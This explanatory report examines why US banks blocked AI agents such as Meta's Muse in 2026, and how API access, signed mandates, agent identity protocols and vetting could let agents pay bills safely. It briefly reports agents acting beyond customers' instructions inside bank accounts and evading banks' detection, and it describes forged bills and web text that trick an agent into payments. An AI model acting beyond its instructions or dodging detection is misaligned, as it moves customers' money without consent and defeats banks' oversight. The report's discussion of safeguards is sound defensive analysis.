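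PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan plans to use a tool called Smart Cash to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products. A bank that wanted only to keep cash idle wouldn't build this, but the money would stay with JPMorgan if the brokerage products are its own. The tool is also hard to reconcile with any claim that automatic transfers are inherently too dangerous, although JPMorgan can reasonably say that it knows its own software better than it knows Muse.

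The timing of the blocks is weak evidence of whether banks were worried about theft or about deposits, since either worry would explain acting in October. Dimon announced JPMorgan's policy 16 days after Slok's note, but Muse had launched only a few weeks earlier, and Hong reports that several security incidents involving AI agents had already raised concerns.

Banks trying to protect their cheap deposits would have allowed agents read access and blocked write access. An agent with read access can tell a customer that their $10,000 is earning $10 a year, but the customer still has to make the transfer, and inertia keeps many from doing so. Blocking only write access therefore protects most of these deposits. A bank that cared only about theft would do the same, because a thief needs write access to take the money.

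Even if the banks have a commercial motive, their security argument could still be right. An agent with a customer's password can empty the account whether or not the bank profits from idle cash. The critics have interests too. Meta wants people to use Muse, and Rampell's firm backs companies that compete with banks. When the fintech groups complained in 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association replied that data aggregators wanted a "free ride" on the money banks had spent protecting customers' data. Motives matter mostly for predicting what the banks will do once an agent addresses their security objections.

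Some evidence suggests that banks will let agents in. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, reports that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design Meta's official channel for them, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude outside agents forever. This doesn't show that banks will let agents move deposits, because the channel could let an agent pay a utility bill but not transfer savings.

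Whether a bank lets approved agents send money to the customer's own account at another bank is therefore the most informative thing to watch. Such a transfer carries less risk of theft than a payment to a stranger, as long as the bank has confirmed who owns the receiving account. A criminal might open an account in the customer's name, so a waiting period for new accounts would be reasonable. But if a bank let approved agents pay strangers but not move $6,000 to the customer's own savings account elsewhere, security would be a poor explanation for the restriction.

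Limits on the size and speed of transfers could also indicate a bank's motive. A bank worried about errors would apply similar limits whether an outside agent moved money into the bank's own brokerage products or to a rival. Tight limits only on money leaving the bank would look more like an effort to protect deposits. Fear of a bank run could explain some of the difference, but only for limits that take effect when many customers withdraw at once.

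The reasons banks give for refusing an agent will also matter. If a bank tells Meta that text on a web page can trick Muse into making a payment, Meta can try to fix the problem and apply again. Schwab has said it wants to control "the experience", which doesn't identify a flaw that an agent's maker could fix.

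## Controlled access through bank APIs

Several groups have called for controlled access, but none has committed to much. The executives who told Mills that they needed a middle ground spoke anonymously. Albu reports that Bank of America is working on liability rules, which suggests that it doesn't plan to refuse agents' payments forever. But none of the three banks, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Citi, has given a date for write access.

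Some supporters of controlled access also support the blocks for now. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the authentication standards group FIDO Alliance, says in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) that banks are right to limit or stop agents without verifiable credentials showing who they are and what they may do. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that a panelist named Athinathan wanted agents to enter through a "choke point" that the bank controls, at least until official rules exist. In TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, columnist Eric Hal Schwartz likes the idea of an AI that sorts his bills but considers giving it access to a bank account a different matter. As a customer, he hopes banks will stop short of a full ban.

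FDX, the standards body, has done the most detailed work. It has about 200 member organizations but can't make a bank adopt its standards. The work began in late 2025, when its governing body set up a task force on AI agents. JPMorgan has taken part. Matt Setless, the bank's head of product for open banking, spoke at an FDX webinar on agents in July 2026, three months before Dimon announced the block.

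### Three roles for an agent

In its April brief, FDX's task force described three roles that an agent can play when a customer shares bank data.

**API client.** A company that already has API credentials from the bank uses an agent to decide which requests to send. In the task force's example, an expense-sorting app runs a fixed script every night to fetch new transactions. The company replaces the script with an agent that chooses which accounts and dates to query and how to handle failed requests. The bank still sees the same company using the same credentials. With write access, the agent could also start transfers.

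As a consent manager, the agent handles the customer's permissions. It might renew a budgeting app's access when that access expires, or decide whether the app may see another account.

**Password user.** The agent logs in to the bank's website as the customer, as Muse can.

The existing framework for sharing bank data relies on the bank, or an aggregator working with it, knowing which company receives the data. That company has signed a contract, its token limits what it can request, and the bank can cancel the token. An API client fits this framework with little change. A consent manager fits less well, because the framework was designed for a person to read each permission screen, and the agent may belong to a company that has no contract with the bank. But the budgeting app still has a contract, and its token still limits what it can do. Only an agent with a password is entirely outside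 the framework, because it has no contract, token or limits.

In its recap of the July webinar, FDX (2026) reported that some popular AI tools decline when a user asks them to log in to a bank with a password and collect transactions. Open-source tools can still do this, and banks told FDX that traffic from these tools was rising and was harder to detect than large-scale scraping from the cloud.

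Programmers who relied on password access used to have to keep repairing their scraping scripts and finding ways around banks' blocks. An agent that can navigate a redesigned page on its own needs less of that work. FDX's participants therefore discussed making the API, which they called the "front door", work better than the password for both customers and developers. That would be hard to do with a read-only API when a customer wants the agent to pay a bill.

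### Paying a $180 electricity bill

Suppose a customer wants an agent to pay her electricity bill each month. The illustrative process below combines safeguards that banks and FDX's participants have discussed, but most North American banks could not run it today.

1. **Sign-in.** The agent's app sends the customer to her bank's own sign-in page, so the agent never receives her password.
2. **Permission.** The bank shows her what the agent is asking for. She gives it read access to the balance of one checking account. She also gives it write access to pay one named payee, her electricity company, up to $250 a month until the end of the year. Any payment above $150 will need her approval.
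3. **Request.** A bill for $180 arrives by email. The agent checks that the account holds enough money, then sends the bank a payment request with the payee, the amount, the date and a unique reference number.
4. **Checks.** The bank's software confirms that the token is valid, that the payee is the one she named and that the payment would keep the month's total under $250. Because $180 is above $150, the software holds the payment.
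5. **Approval.** The bank's app shows her the payee and the amount, and she approves with her fingerprint. The bank writes this message from the payment request itself, so a confused agent can't misdescribe what she is approving.
6. **Payment and log.** The bank sends the money. It records the request, the company that sent it, the checks and her approval. The agent's company keeps the bill and her original instruction.
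7. **Revocation.** In September she decides to stop using the agent and turns off its access in the bank's app. The bank rejects the agent's next request. Her password and her other apps are unaffected.

The limits matter most when something goes wrong. If a criminal emails a forged bill with a different account number, the bank refuses the payment because that account doesn't belong to the named payee. If the agent loses its connection and resends the same request, the bank recognizes the reference number and doesn't pay twice. If the agent mistakenly creates a new request, the bank refuses it because a second $180 would bring the month's total to $360, which is over the limit.

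The agent could still make some mistakes. For example, it could pay a forged $140 bill that names the real electricity company without asking, because the amount is below the approval threshold. But the money would go to the electricity company and would probably appear as a credit on the customer's account there. Limiting payments to named payees does more to prevent theft than the spending cap does, because it keeps the money from reaching a thief.

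Most electricity companies already offer automatic payment, which does much of this without AI. An agent would be more useful if it noticed that a bill was twice the usual amount, or waited until payday to pay it. It could do part of this with read access alone, by warning the customer about the bill and leaving her to pay it. For one bill a month, write access saves her perhaps a minute. It is more useful to someone who has a dozen bills or tends to ignore reminders.

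### What agents can already do through APIs

Agents already read bank data through APIs on a large scale. In May 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT Pro subscribers connect their bank accounts through Plaid, so the chatbot could use their balances and spending to answer questions. OpenAI has said more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about personal finance every month, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra's AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026). Most of them have presumably not connected an account.

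The August connection between Plaid and Sierra works differently because Sierra's agents serve businesses. If a loan applicant talking to a lender's agent falls short of the required credit score, the agent can ask for permission to connect the applicant's bank account during the conversation, review the money going in and out, and continue with the application. Previously, the applicant had to wait for a loan officer to check their income and spending by hand. Sierra is using the same approach for insurance claims and fraud cases.

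PYMNTS says that ChatGPT's connection answers questions while Sierra's takes action, but Sierra's agent takes that action on the loan application. At the applicant's bank, it only reads data, as ChatGPT does. Neither connection shows that a bank is willing to let an outside agent make a payment.

A bank can also offer agents its own interface, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic developed MCP as a common way for agents to find and use outside tools and data, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. Two small digital banks, Griffin in Britain and Grasshopper in the United States, offer agents a direct interface. The operations a bank includes in its interface determine whether agents get read access, write access or both.

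The closest American example of write access comes from a brokerage. American Banker reports that Robinhood offers accounts for agents that keep the agent's money separate from the customer's other funds, limit what the agent can do and include a kill switch. The customer bears the risk, but if she puts $500 in such an account and the agent can't borrow, it can't lose more than $500, even if every other limit fails. A bank could do something similar for bills by giving the agent a token for a separate account, to which the customer could add $250 a month. She would not have to rely on the bank's software to limit what the agent spends from her main account.

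Robinhood and the German bank Scalable Capital give agents limited write access, so a financial firm can do this. Both mainly offer investing, though, and a mistaken payment is harder to undo than a mistaken trade. A trade usually leaves the customer holding an asset in the same account, while a payment sends the money to someone else.

### Most banks have not built write access

FDX found that most institutions in North America that share customers' data have not built write access for third parties, except in individually negotiated partnerships. A bank that wanted to approve Muse for bill payments might therefore have no interface to connect it to. A delay is easier to defend when the bank has to build and test an interface as well as change a policy.

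Write access needs more from that interface than read access does. An app can repeat a failed balance request, but before it repeats a failed payment request, it has to find out whether the money left the account. The bank also has to handle approvals, canceled payments and disputes, and connect all of this to its existing payment and fraud systems. A panelist at FDX's webinar warned that building the infrastructure for agents could take some companies a lot of time and money, and said many were looking for ways to work with the systems they already had.

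Instead of waiting for a common standard, banks could negotiate with each agent maker separately. That would work for Meta or OpenAI, which are large enough to get a bank's attention, but it would scale badly. If ten banks each connected separately to 20 agent makers, they would need 200 connections. With a common standard, each of the 30 companies would need to build only one connection, although they would still have to agree on terms. Private deals would also favor the biggest AI companies, which is a problem for people who want customers to choose their own agents.

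Card companies may offer a quicker route for some payments. In March, FDX's task force surveyed other organizations' work and found several systems designed for agents that buy things. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, provides payment credentials for purchases that an agent starts. If the electricity company accepted such a credential, the agent could pay the $180 without access to the customer's bank account. These systems are for paying merchants, so they wouldn't help a customer who wants to move savings to another bank.

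### An agent's purpose can change with each request

A budgeting app has a fixed purpose, so its developer knows in advance which data it needs. But a customer may use the same AI agent to make a budget and later to compare mortgages. In an example from FDX's task force, a customer lets an assistant read checking account transactions for budgeting, then asks whether they are paying too much for insurance. The assistant decides that it needs the full account history, including insurance payments it has no permission to see. A traditional app would need a new registration and new consent to access that data.

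One response is for the agent to request every permission it might need at the start. Apps with several functions often do this already, even if a customer uses only some of those functions. This is convenient, but it lets the agent see years of transactions when the customer has asked only about this month's groceries. Asking again for each new task is safer, but customers may stop reading the requests.

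FDX's participants proposed a compromise in which the customer sets a purpose and a time limit. For the insurance question, the assistant could request access to the past 12 months of payments to insurers, which would expire the next day. The bank would need to offer narrower permissions than it does now, because FDX's standards have generally grouped data into broad clusters. An agent can also misidentify what it needs, and FDX listed "hallucination of purpose" among the problems to solve.

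Turning a conversation into a permission is also hard. Ankit Agarwal, chief technology officer of Skyfire, which builds payment systems for agents, argued at the webinar that a customer's broad statement of intent can be "dubious". Over a long conversation, the customer and the company receiving the request may interpret it differently. "Make sure my bills get paid" could mean only the electricity bill, or it could include a $900 hospital bill that the customer planned to dispute. Nate Soffio of the identity company Prove suggested adding a clear step where open-ended chat becomes an authorized action. In the electricity example, the permission screen and the approval message serve as that step.

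People disagree about how much this unpredictability should worry a bank. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, said that decades of security design had relied on predictable software, and that agents may break that assumption. FDX's task force accepted that a language model may interpret the same data differently each time, but pointed out that it still produces an ordinary structured API request. The bank can check whether a payment is for $180 to the electricity company without knowing how the agent decided to send it.

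The task force's argument is stronger for write access than for read access. Every payment has a payee and an amount, which the bank can check against set limits. The bank would find it much harder to judge whether a request for 12 months of transactions is reasonable, because that depends on what the customer asked the agent to do. But an agent with narrow payment permissions, such as one that can pay only one electricity company, is far less flexible than the general assistant that Meta advertises.

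### Where the data goes after it leaves the bank

An AI agent may combine parts from several companies. The slides for FDX's July webinar, *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, divide a typical product into the app the customer sees, the code that coordinates each step, the tools that fetch data and the language model. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies the app, the coordinating code and the model, and an aggregator may supply the data. A small finance app might use a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The bank, or its aggregator, has a contract with the app's provider but may not have one with the model's provider.

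FDX's task force called this the "third-hop problem". Suppose the app retrieves a customer's transactions through the bank's API and sends them to a model company to sort into categories. The model company then holds the customer's financial data, but the agreement between the bank and the app may not bind it. If the model company keeps the data too long or suffers a breach, the bank may not know that the company was involved.

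The app can reduce this risk by sending the model less data. It could ask what kind of business a merchant code refers to without giving the customer's name, the date or the amount. In the electricity example, ordinary code could compare the balance with the $180 bill and tell the model only that there is enough money. Some apps could also run a model on the customer's device or the app company's own servers, so the data never reaches another company.

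The bank can't easily check that an app does any of this, because it sees only the request to its API. It could require safeguards by contract. FDX's participants also proposed attaching information to the data about which companies will handle it. A panelist from a large bank called for "downstream agent risk management", which would extend the checks banks already make on companies that receive customers' data. FDX noted that letting banks see beyond the API request may be among the harder problems to solve.

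The October blocks do little about this problem. It comes mostly from read access, which most of the US banks that explained their policies still allow. An agent cannot empty an account that a customer connects through an approved provider, but the customer's transaction history may still pass through several companies.

### Revoking access does not delete the data

Canceling a token stops an agent from getting new data, but the agent's company can keep the data it already has. Ordinary apps can also keep data after they are disconnected, and customers sometimes want them to. For example, someone who disconnects a bank from a payments app probably doesn't expect the app to delete their account number.

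Deletion is harder with an agent because the data may be in more places. The FDX slides show that financial data can end up in conversation logs, transaction databases and the agent's long-term memory, and that a company might also use it to train a model. In an example from FDX's task force, a customer revokes a finance app's access after the app's agent has added six months of transactions to its memory, which also holds summaries of the customer's spending. The memory is a vector store, a database that represents pieces of text as lists of numbers so that the agent can find related information.

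A company can delete a transaction from an ordinary database by finding the right row, but an agent's summaries are harder to delete. A note that the customer usually runs short of money in the last week of the month comes from dozens of transactions and may not mention any of them. The company could make deletion easier by labeling each note with the bank connection it came from or giving it an expiry date. Neither would help much if the company had already trained a model on the data, so it would be simpler to forbid training on it from the start.

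FDX's technical standards have not traditionally covered how long companies keep data or how they delete it. The task force left open whether agents call for a new standard or whether contracts and regulation should continue to govern retention and deletion.

A customer can take back write access more easily than read access. Once the customer in the electricity example revokes the token, the agent can't make any more payments, although those already made stand. But the agent's company may keep records of her balances and bills for years. Write access is more dangerous while it lasts, so banks have good reason to worry about it more, but read access deserves more scrutiny than it received in the October statements.

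### Progress towards a standard

In March, FDX's task force surveyed the field and found that no outside organization had defined technical standards for agents that use APIs to access financial data with a customer's permission. FDX asked the industry for comments by 29 May and received 30 submissions totaling more than 500 pages. It also met with dozens of companies and presented the preliminary results in a July webinar, for which more than 700 people registered.

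According to the FDX slides, the responding companies "converge on the problems" and "diverge on the solutions". They agreed that changing purposes, human approval, stored data and the gap between read and write access all needed work. Their disagreements included whether an agent needs an identity separate from the company running it. FDX collected ten types of proposal, ranging from clearer API descriptions that an AI can interpret to extra authentication for risky actions.

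Several speakers favored building on existing standards. Tom Carpenter of Mastercard wanted the industry to amend current standards before writing new ones, and to preserve the control and security that consumers had gained over the past decade. FDX said the submissions also favored adopting other organizations' work on matters such as agent identity and writing new rules only for financial data. One possible result, marked with a question mark on the slides, is an "agent-safe" profile of the FDX API, a stricter set of rules for using the existing standard.

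In July, FDX promised a synthesis paper on the submissions within a few weeks. It planned to set priorities and possibly produce a working draft in August and September, then begin formal standards work in October. The banks announced their blocks that same month, so even if FDX kept to its timetable, they would not yet have had a finished industry standard for agents to adopt.

A standard also doesn't guarantee that banks will want to use it. Bill Fisher of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argued at the webinar that solutions would depend on markets and incentives as well as technical standards. Banks may therefore build write access for paying bills, which keeps customers using their accounts, before they build it for moving savings.

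Governments can change those incentives. In November, Canada named FDX as the technical standards body for its open banking system, giving banks and finance apps there a common framework for sharing data. But write access is still to come, according to *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority* (Sandle, 2026). Canadian customers may therefore be able to show an agent their electricity payments through an official channel well before they can use that channel to pay the bill.

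## How a bank could identify and vet an agent

A bank that builds a channel for agents has to both identify and vet them. Identifying an agent means working out who is behind a request, and vetting it means deciding whether it is safe enough to admit. Identification is easier, but it doesn't show that an agent is safe, because a scammer can buy a web domain, create a cryptographic key and identify himself correctly every time.

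Much of this problem is older than AI. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. She adds that standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades without fully resolving them, and that AI makes the unresolved problems arise faster and on a larger scale.

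### Operator, model and customer

A bank trying to identify an agent could want to know which company operates it, which language model it uses, or which customer authorized it. FDX pointed out in its July webinar that several companies may supply the parts of one agent, so a company that tells a bank it uses "AI agents" has told it almost nothing about the risk.

The operator matters most because it is the company the bank can contract with, call at night and cut off. It can prove its identity by signing each request with a private cryptographic key that it keeps secret. The bank then uses the matching public key to check that the signature was made with that private key. *Agent Authentication Protocol* (Shonibare, 2026), a draft by one individual, ties the operator's identity to its domain name, so a bank would know which domain's owner was behind the agent. If a customer runs an open-source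 agent on her own laptop, she is the operator, and there is no company to vet.

The model is much harder to check. An operator can tell the bank which model it uses, but a payment request looks the same whichever model wrote it. If a bank tests an agent in March and the agent's maker switches to a cheaper model in June, the agent's name and key stay the same, but the test results no longer apply. The bank would need a contract requiring the maker to report such changes. The bank has less need to know which model wrote each request, since a spending cap works the same way for every model.

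When a customer signs in on the bank's own page and grants an agent access, the bank learns who authorized the agent, but this doesn't settle exactly what she agreed to.

### What a signed mandate adds

A mandate is a digital record of what a customer allows an agent to do, signed with a key the customer controls. At the FDX webinar, Nate Soffio of Prove compared it to a permission slip that travels with the agent.

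Take the customer who lets an agent pay her electricity company up to $250 a month until the end of the year. The mandate would name her, the agent's operator and the electricity company, and would state the task, the cap and the expiry date. She reads it on her phone and approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a private key stored in its security chip. If anyone later changes $250 to $2,500, the signature no longer matches. The agent sends the mandate along with each payment request, and the bank runs these checks:

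1. The signature on the request matches the public key of an operator the bank has approved.
2. The signature on the mandate matches the key the customer registered with the bank.
3. The mandate names this operator, so another agent can't use a stolen copy.
4. The payee, amount and date are within the mandate, counting anything the agent has already paid this month.
5. The customer hasn't canceled the mandate, and the bank hasn't already processed this request.

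If any check fails, the bank refuses the payment.

An ordinary token with limits can already do most of this, but the mandate adds evidence of the customer's permission. With a token, the record of that permission is in the bank's own database, and the customer has to trust it in a dispute. Anyone with her public key, including the agent's maker or a court, can check a signed mandate, and the bank can't alter it without invalidating the signature. This answers part of the banks' complaint that they can't see what the customer authorized.

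Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a specification for agents that shop, shows how much a mandate could record. If the customer is present, she signs a "Cart Mandate" with the exact goods, price and payee. If she wants the agent to buy something later, such as two concert tickets for at most $1,000 as soon as they go on sale, she signs an "Intent Mandate". This can include an expiry time and the agent's own restatement of her request, so she can notice a misunderstanding before she signs. If the purchase turns out to be wrong, everyone can compare it with the restatement.

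A third document, the "Payment Mandate", can show the card network and the issuing bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The bank doesn't automatically see the whole shopping request, although network rules can require more detail if the customer consents.

But a signature can't show that the customer read what she signed. A broad mandate also protects her poorly. If she signs one to "pay my household bills, up to $500 each", a forged $400 plumbing invoice could pass all five checks. Narrow mandates are safer, but she would have to sign more of them, which could bring back consent fatigue.

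### Amazon's block of Muse

Retailers faced the identification problem before the banks did. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, on 20 September, complaining that it did not identify itself when it visited the store. Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

Three days after the block, PayPal agreed to work with Muse on shopping and checkout. Adams (2026), in *PayPal partners with Meta's Muse AI assistant*, reports that PayPal was looking for new ways to increase its payment volume. PayPal earns money when an agent's purchase goes through PayPal, while Amazon has its own assistant to protect, so security was probably not the only reason the two companies treated Muse differently.

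Meta and Sierra announced Poppy, their Personal Agent Protocol, on 6 October, sixteen days after Amazon's block. That is a short time to design a standard and recruit partners, so the work had probably begun before the block, but Poppy addresses the same complaint. According to the Personal Agent Protocol website, companies are wasting effort detecting agents while agents waste effort avoiding detection. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Walmart, Stripe, Shopify and the mortgage lender Rocket among the launch partners, but none of the large banks.

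### How the Personal Agent Protocol would work at a bank

The first step is discovery, in which an agent reads a file called poppy.json that a company publishes at a fixed address on its website. The file specifies how the agent can sign in, what permissions it can request and which APIs or web pages it may use. The agent begins in a guest session, without signing in to any account. At a bank, it could use this session to look up mortgage rates.

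To go further, the customer signs in on the bank's own page through OAuth and chooses whether the agent can view her account, make changes, or both. Her choices apply within limits set by the bank, which decides which agents to admit and what they can see or change. The bank can also require her approval before a particular action.

The protocol also lets an agent sign in with the customer's email and password if a company allows it. A bank could turn this option off, and very likely would, given what the banks said in October.

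A bank with no payment API could let an agent use its existing web pages, because the same session can cover a company's website as well as its APIs. The agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, so the bank could recognize the agent and apply the customer's permissions on each page. For a read-only agent, the bank would have to disable every button that sends money or changes account details. Adapting its pages may be less work than building a payment API, but if the bank overlooked a page, the agent could do something the customer never allowed.

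Draft 0.1 of the specification appeared on 9 October under an open license. It let customers choose read-only or write access and left payments and finer permissions for later, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker. JPMorgan announced its block four days later, so it could hardly have adopted the protocol instead.

Version 1.0 followed in mid-November. Its sample file, for a store, separates permission to see orders from permission to change them and marks changes as irreversible. A bank could similarly separate permission to pay a saved payee from permission to add a new one. A signed payment mandate would be most useful to a bank, but signed approvals and payments tied to them are still on the roadmap, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

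Developers have started to build some of the missing safeguards. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software based on the October draft in which a company proposes an exact action and the customer approves it before the agent confirms. If the amount changed, the customer would have to approve again. The software also gives each company a different ID for the same person, so that her bank and airline can't use the ID to match their records. Separate IDs are one answer to Flanagan's concern about what identifying an agent reveals about the person behind it.

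The poppy.json file can't stop an agent that ignores it. Meta has turned the protocol on for all Muse users, and Muse now looks for the file first on every site it visits. Other agents may not check for it. A bank that adopted the protocol would still have to detect and block agents that log in with a customer's password.

### Mercury and Synchrony

In November, Sierra named three companies as adopters, two of them in finance. Mercury, a financial technology company that provides business and personal banking, has gone further by letting customers' agents check balances, review recent transactions and organize receipts. The agents can also request transfers, which Mercury sends only after the request has gone through the account's approval policy.

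Mercury therefore lets an outside agent start a transfer, which JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi do not allow. Its approach may be hard to extend to households. A business often has rules about who may prepare a payment and who must approve it, and an agent can replace the employee who prepares it. Most people with a checking account have no such rules, so a bank would have to create some for them.

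Synchrony, which issues store credit cards, is much less advanced. Sierra listed it among the adopters but wrote only that Synchrony was exploring how agents could help people find products with their budget and its financing in mind. PyTorchKR interprets this as an idea under review.

On 17 November, Mercury's poppy.json file still used version 0.4 of the standard, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't use it. Mercury can fix this easily, but a bank planning to let agents move money might reasonably wait until the standard stops changing.

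None of the banks that announced blocks in October is among Sierra's three adopters. This is consistent with Beliūnas's report that some of the blocking banks are helping to design Meta's channel, because a bank can comment on a draft without admitting any agents. More than 100 companies are now design partners.

### Visa's and Google's protocols

Visa and the internet security company Cloudflare back the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a company confirm an agent's identity on each request. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) contrasts this with Poppy, which mainly establishes whether, and to what extent, the customer has allowed the agent to act on her account. AP2 mainly proves what she agreed to buy.

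| Protocol | Main backers | What it tells a company | Main gap for a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) | Meta, Sierra | What the customer lets the agent do at this company | Signed approvals and payments are still to come |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, Cloudflare | Which agent sent the request | Leaves open what the customer allowed |
| AP2 | Google | What the customer agreed to buy | The first version covers cards; bank transfers come later |

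These protocols compete less than the news coverage suggests. In *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, Dina (2026) called Visa's protocol a rival and noted that Stripe and Shopify were already using it. Three days later, Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI joined Poppy as design partners. As of 11 October, the partner announcements did not include Anthropic, Google or Amazon. A bank could use Visa's protocol to recognize an agent and Poppy to record the customer's permissions, then ask for an AP2-style mandate before a payment.

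Combining them would take work, and there are other candidates. Decagon, an AI company, and Instinct, one of Poppy's launch partners, released a similar protocol called PACT on the day Meta and Sierra announced Poppy. poppy.md predicts that some of these standards will merge or fade. A bank that picks one now might have to replace it in a year.

### Who should vet agents?

None of these protocols can establish whether an agent is safe to admit. Someone would have to check who owns the operator, how the agent handles hostile text, how long the operator keeps its logs, and whether the operator could pay for the damage after a serious failure. A bank, an aggregator, an industry registry or a regulator could do this.

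The simplest arrangement is for each bank to keep its own list of approved agents. Under AP2, companies are expected to start with lists like this, compiled by hand. The bank knows its own systems, and it has good reason to be careful because it will take the customer's call if something goes wrong.

Sean Estrada, who works on standards at Stripe, warned at the FDX webinar that separate registries at each bank would be hard to run at scale and would make agents worse for customers to use. Two other panelists, Bill Fisher and Nishant Kaushik, agreed that fragmentation would slow everyone down. Stripe benefits from common standards because it deals with so many businesses, but the number of US banks supports Estrada's point. There are more than 4,000, and an agent's maker would probably apply to the largest few dozen and leave customers of small banks waiting. Many small banks also couldn't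 afford to test agents themselves.

The AP2 specification argues that approved lists take less work than building a separate connection for every pair of companies. They do require less programming, because everyone uses the same protocol, but they don't help a customer with accounts at two banks if only one bank has approved her agent.

An aggregator such as Plaid could vet an agent once for all the banks it connects to. FDX reported that many aggregators expect to keep this role, since they already check the apps that receive bank data. But an aggregator earns money from the apps it connects, so it has a reason to approve them. Banks might still rely on the aggregator's checks for read access but want to audit them before letting an agent send payments.

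An industry registry would spread the cost more widely. The card industry already does something similar for merchants, with one security standard and outside assessors who check the larger merchants. A registry for agents could have independent labs test them and give every bank the results.

Whoever controls the registry could shut competitors out of every bank that uses it. A customer whose bank refuses her agent can switch banks, but that won't help if all the banks use the same registry. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, suggests that businesses ask who governs a standard, whether anyone can challenge it, and whether an uncertified agent can still reach them. He was writing about Poppy, but his questions apply at least as well to a registry run by banks.

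A regulator could also tell banks what to check. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026), the central bank of Singapore wants a bank to confirm which agent it is dealing with, what that agent may do and how much risk it may take before any money moves. US banks are unlikely to get similar instructions soon, since the federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance for much of 2026. Estrada suggested that regulators refer to open industry standards, so that official and technical rules don't develop separately.

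The most workable option is probably for banks to share one review of each agent's operator and set their own limits. The review could cover the operator's ownership, security tests and insurance, which are the same whichever bank asks. A small bank might then let an approved agent spend $100 a week, while a larger one allows $1,000. Each bank could also accept agents built by customers who can't pay for a review, by giving those agents read access or a separate account holding only as much money as the customer is willing to lose.

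### Do existing contracts already solve the problem?

Some companies that advised FDX doubted that agents need a new form of identity. They argued that banks already register the companies that use their APIs, bind them by contract and manage the risks. They also argued that an agent has no independent standing, so the company that operates it is responsible, as it would be for any other software. Others thought that a signal showing which agent acted, or who operated it, would help when a problem had to be fixed.

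Suppose a company runs a budgeting agent and a bill-paying agent with the same bank credentials, and one of them sends $600 to the wrong payee. The bank knows from its contract which company to call, and the company should be able to use its logs to find which agent made the mistake. If each agent had its own identity, the bank could also block the bill-paying agent at once without blocking the budgeting agent. That benefit doesn't justify keeping every agent out until a new identity system exists.

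The argument from contracts is much weaker when a customer runs the agent herself, because the bank then has only her account agreement to rely on. Even if banks relied on contracts to hold companies responsible, they could still need mandates to establish what the customer wanted.

### The banks' own agents

A bank that vets outside agents may also sell its own agent, which starts with an advantage because it works inside the bank's systems and doesn't need an outside company's approval. The Poppy protocol doesn't remove this advantage, because companies decide which agents to allow and could refuse one that follows the protocol perfectly.

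Mercury's products suggest that a company can offer its own agent without blocking others. In June it launched Mercury Command, which carries out customers' typed requests on its platform (PYMNTS, *Mercury Deploys Conversational AI Interface Across FinTech Platform*, 2026). By November it was also accepting outside agents through Poppy. But Mercury is a smaller company trying to win customers from established banks, and it has less to lose if agents make it easier to switch banks.

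In August, Mercury also started offering businesses payment cards with budget controls for their AI agents (Bacudo, 2026, *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards*). If a business gives each agent its own card, it can see which agent's card paid for what without any new identity protocol, and it can cancel one card without affecting the rest. A thief could still steal the card number, and the card can't move savings, but a bank could offer households something similar now.

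The largest banks have said little about what they are building beyond JPMorgan's protective tools and Smart Cash, and Bank of America's liability rules. The Banking Industry Architecture Network (BIAN), an industry body, has drafted rules that would apply to agents whichever model or software they use. Version 0.9 of BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* is "fail-closed", meaning that an action doesn't go ahead, even if a person ordered it, unless the system can verify the authority for it.

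A bank could apply a rule like that to both its own agent and Muse. If it also published its vetting criteria and tested its own agent against them, an outside company would have a fair basis for challenging a refusal.

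## What the evidence says about agent errors and attacks

The same model will probably misread about as many bills whether it gets into an account with a password or a bank-approved token. Approved agents could still do less harm, because the bank can limit the losses from a mistake and vetting can keep the worst agents out. Neither banks nor researchers appear to have published a direct comparison of the two kinds of access, so the evidence consists of tests on simulated tasks and scattered user reports.

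### Agents inside customers' accounts

The best-known report of agents acting inside bank accounts is the Axios story of 22 October. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told its reporter, Mills, that some banks knew of unauthorized access. She gives no number of cases and mentions no lost money. EconoTimes noted that her story names banks that were responding to the risk but does not say that each had confirmed an incident. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections.

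There is little doubt about her story's claim that agents log in with passwords customers have given them, since Schwab counts the attempts it blocks every day. Its claim that some agents went beyond their instructions is weaker, because banks mostly can't see those instructions. On the October earnings call, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, called password-sharing services insecure, but EconoTimes' account of his remarks includes no figure for losses either.

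### Muse's early mistakes

The Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behavior by Muse. The agent had passed 10 million downloads by then, so this small number of complaints from Meta's own staff can't show how often it goes wrong. Employees also use different versions of Muse than the public does, a Meta spokesperson said in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026).

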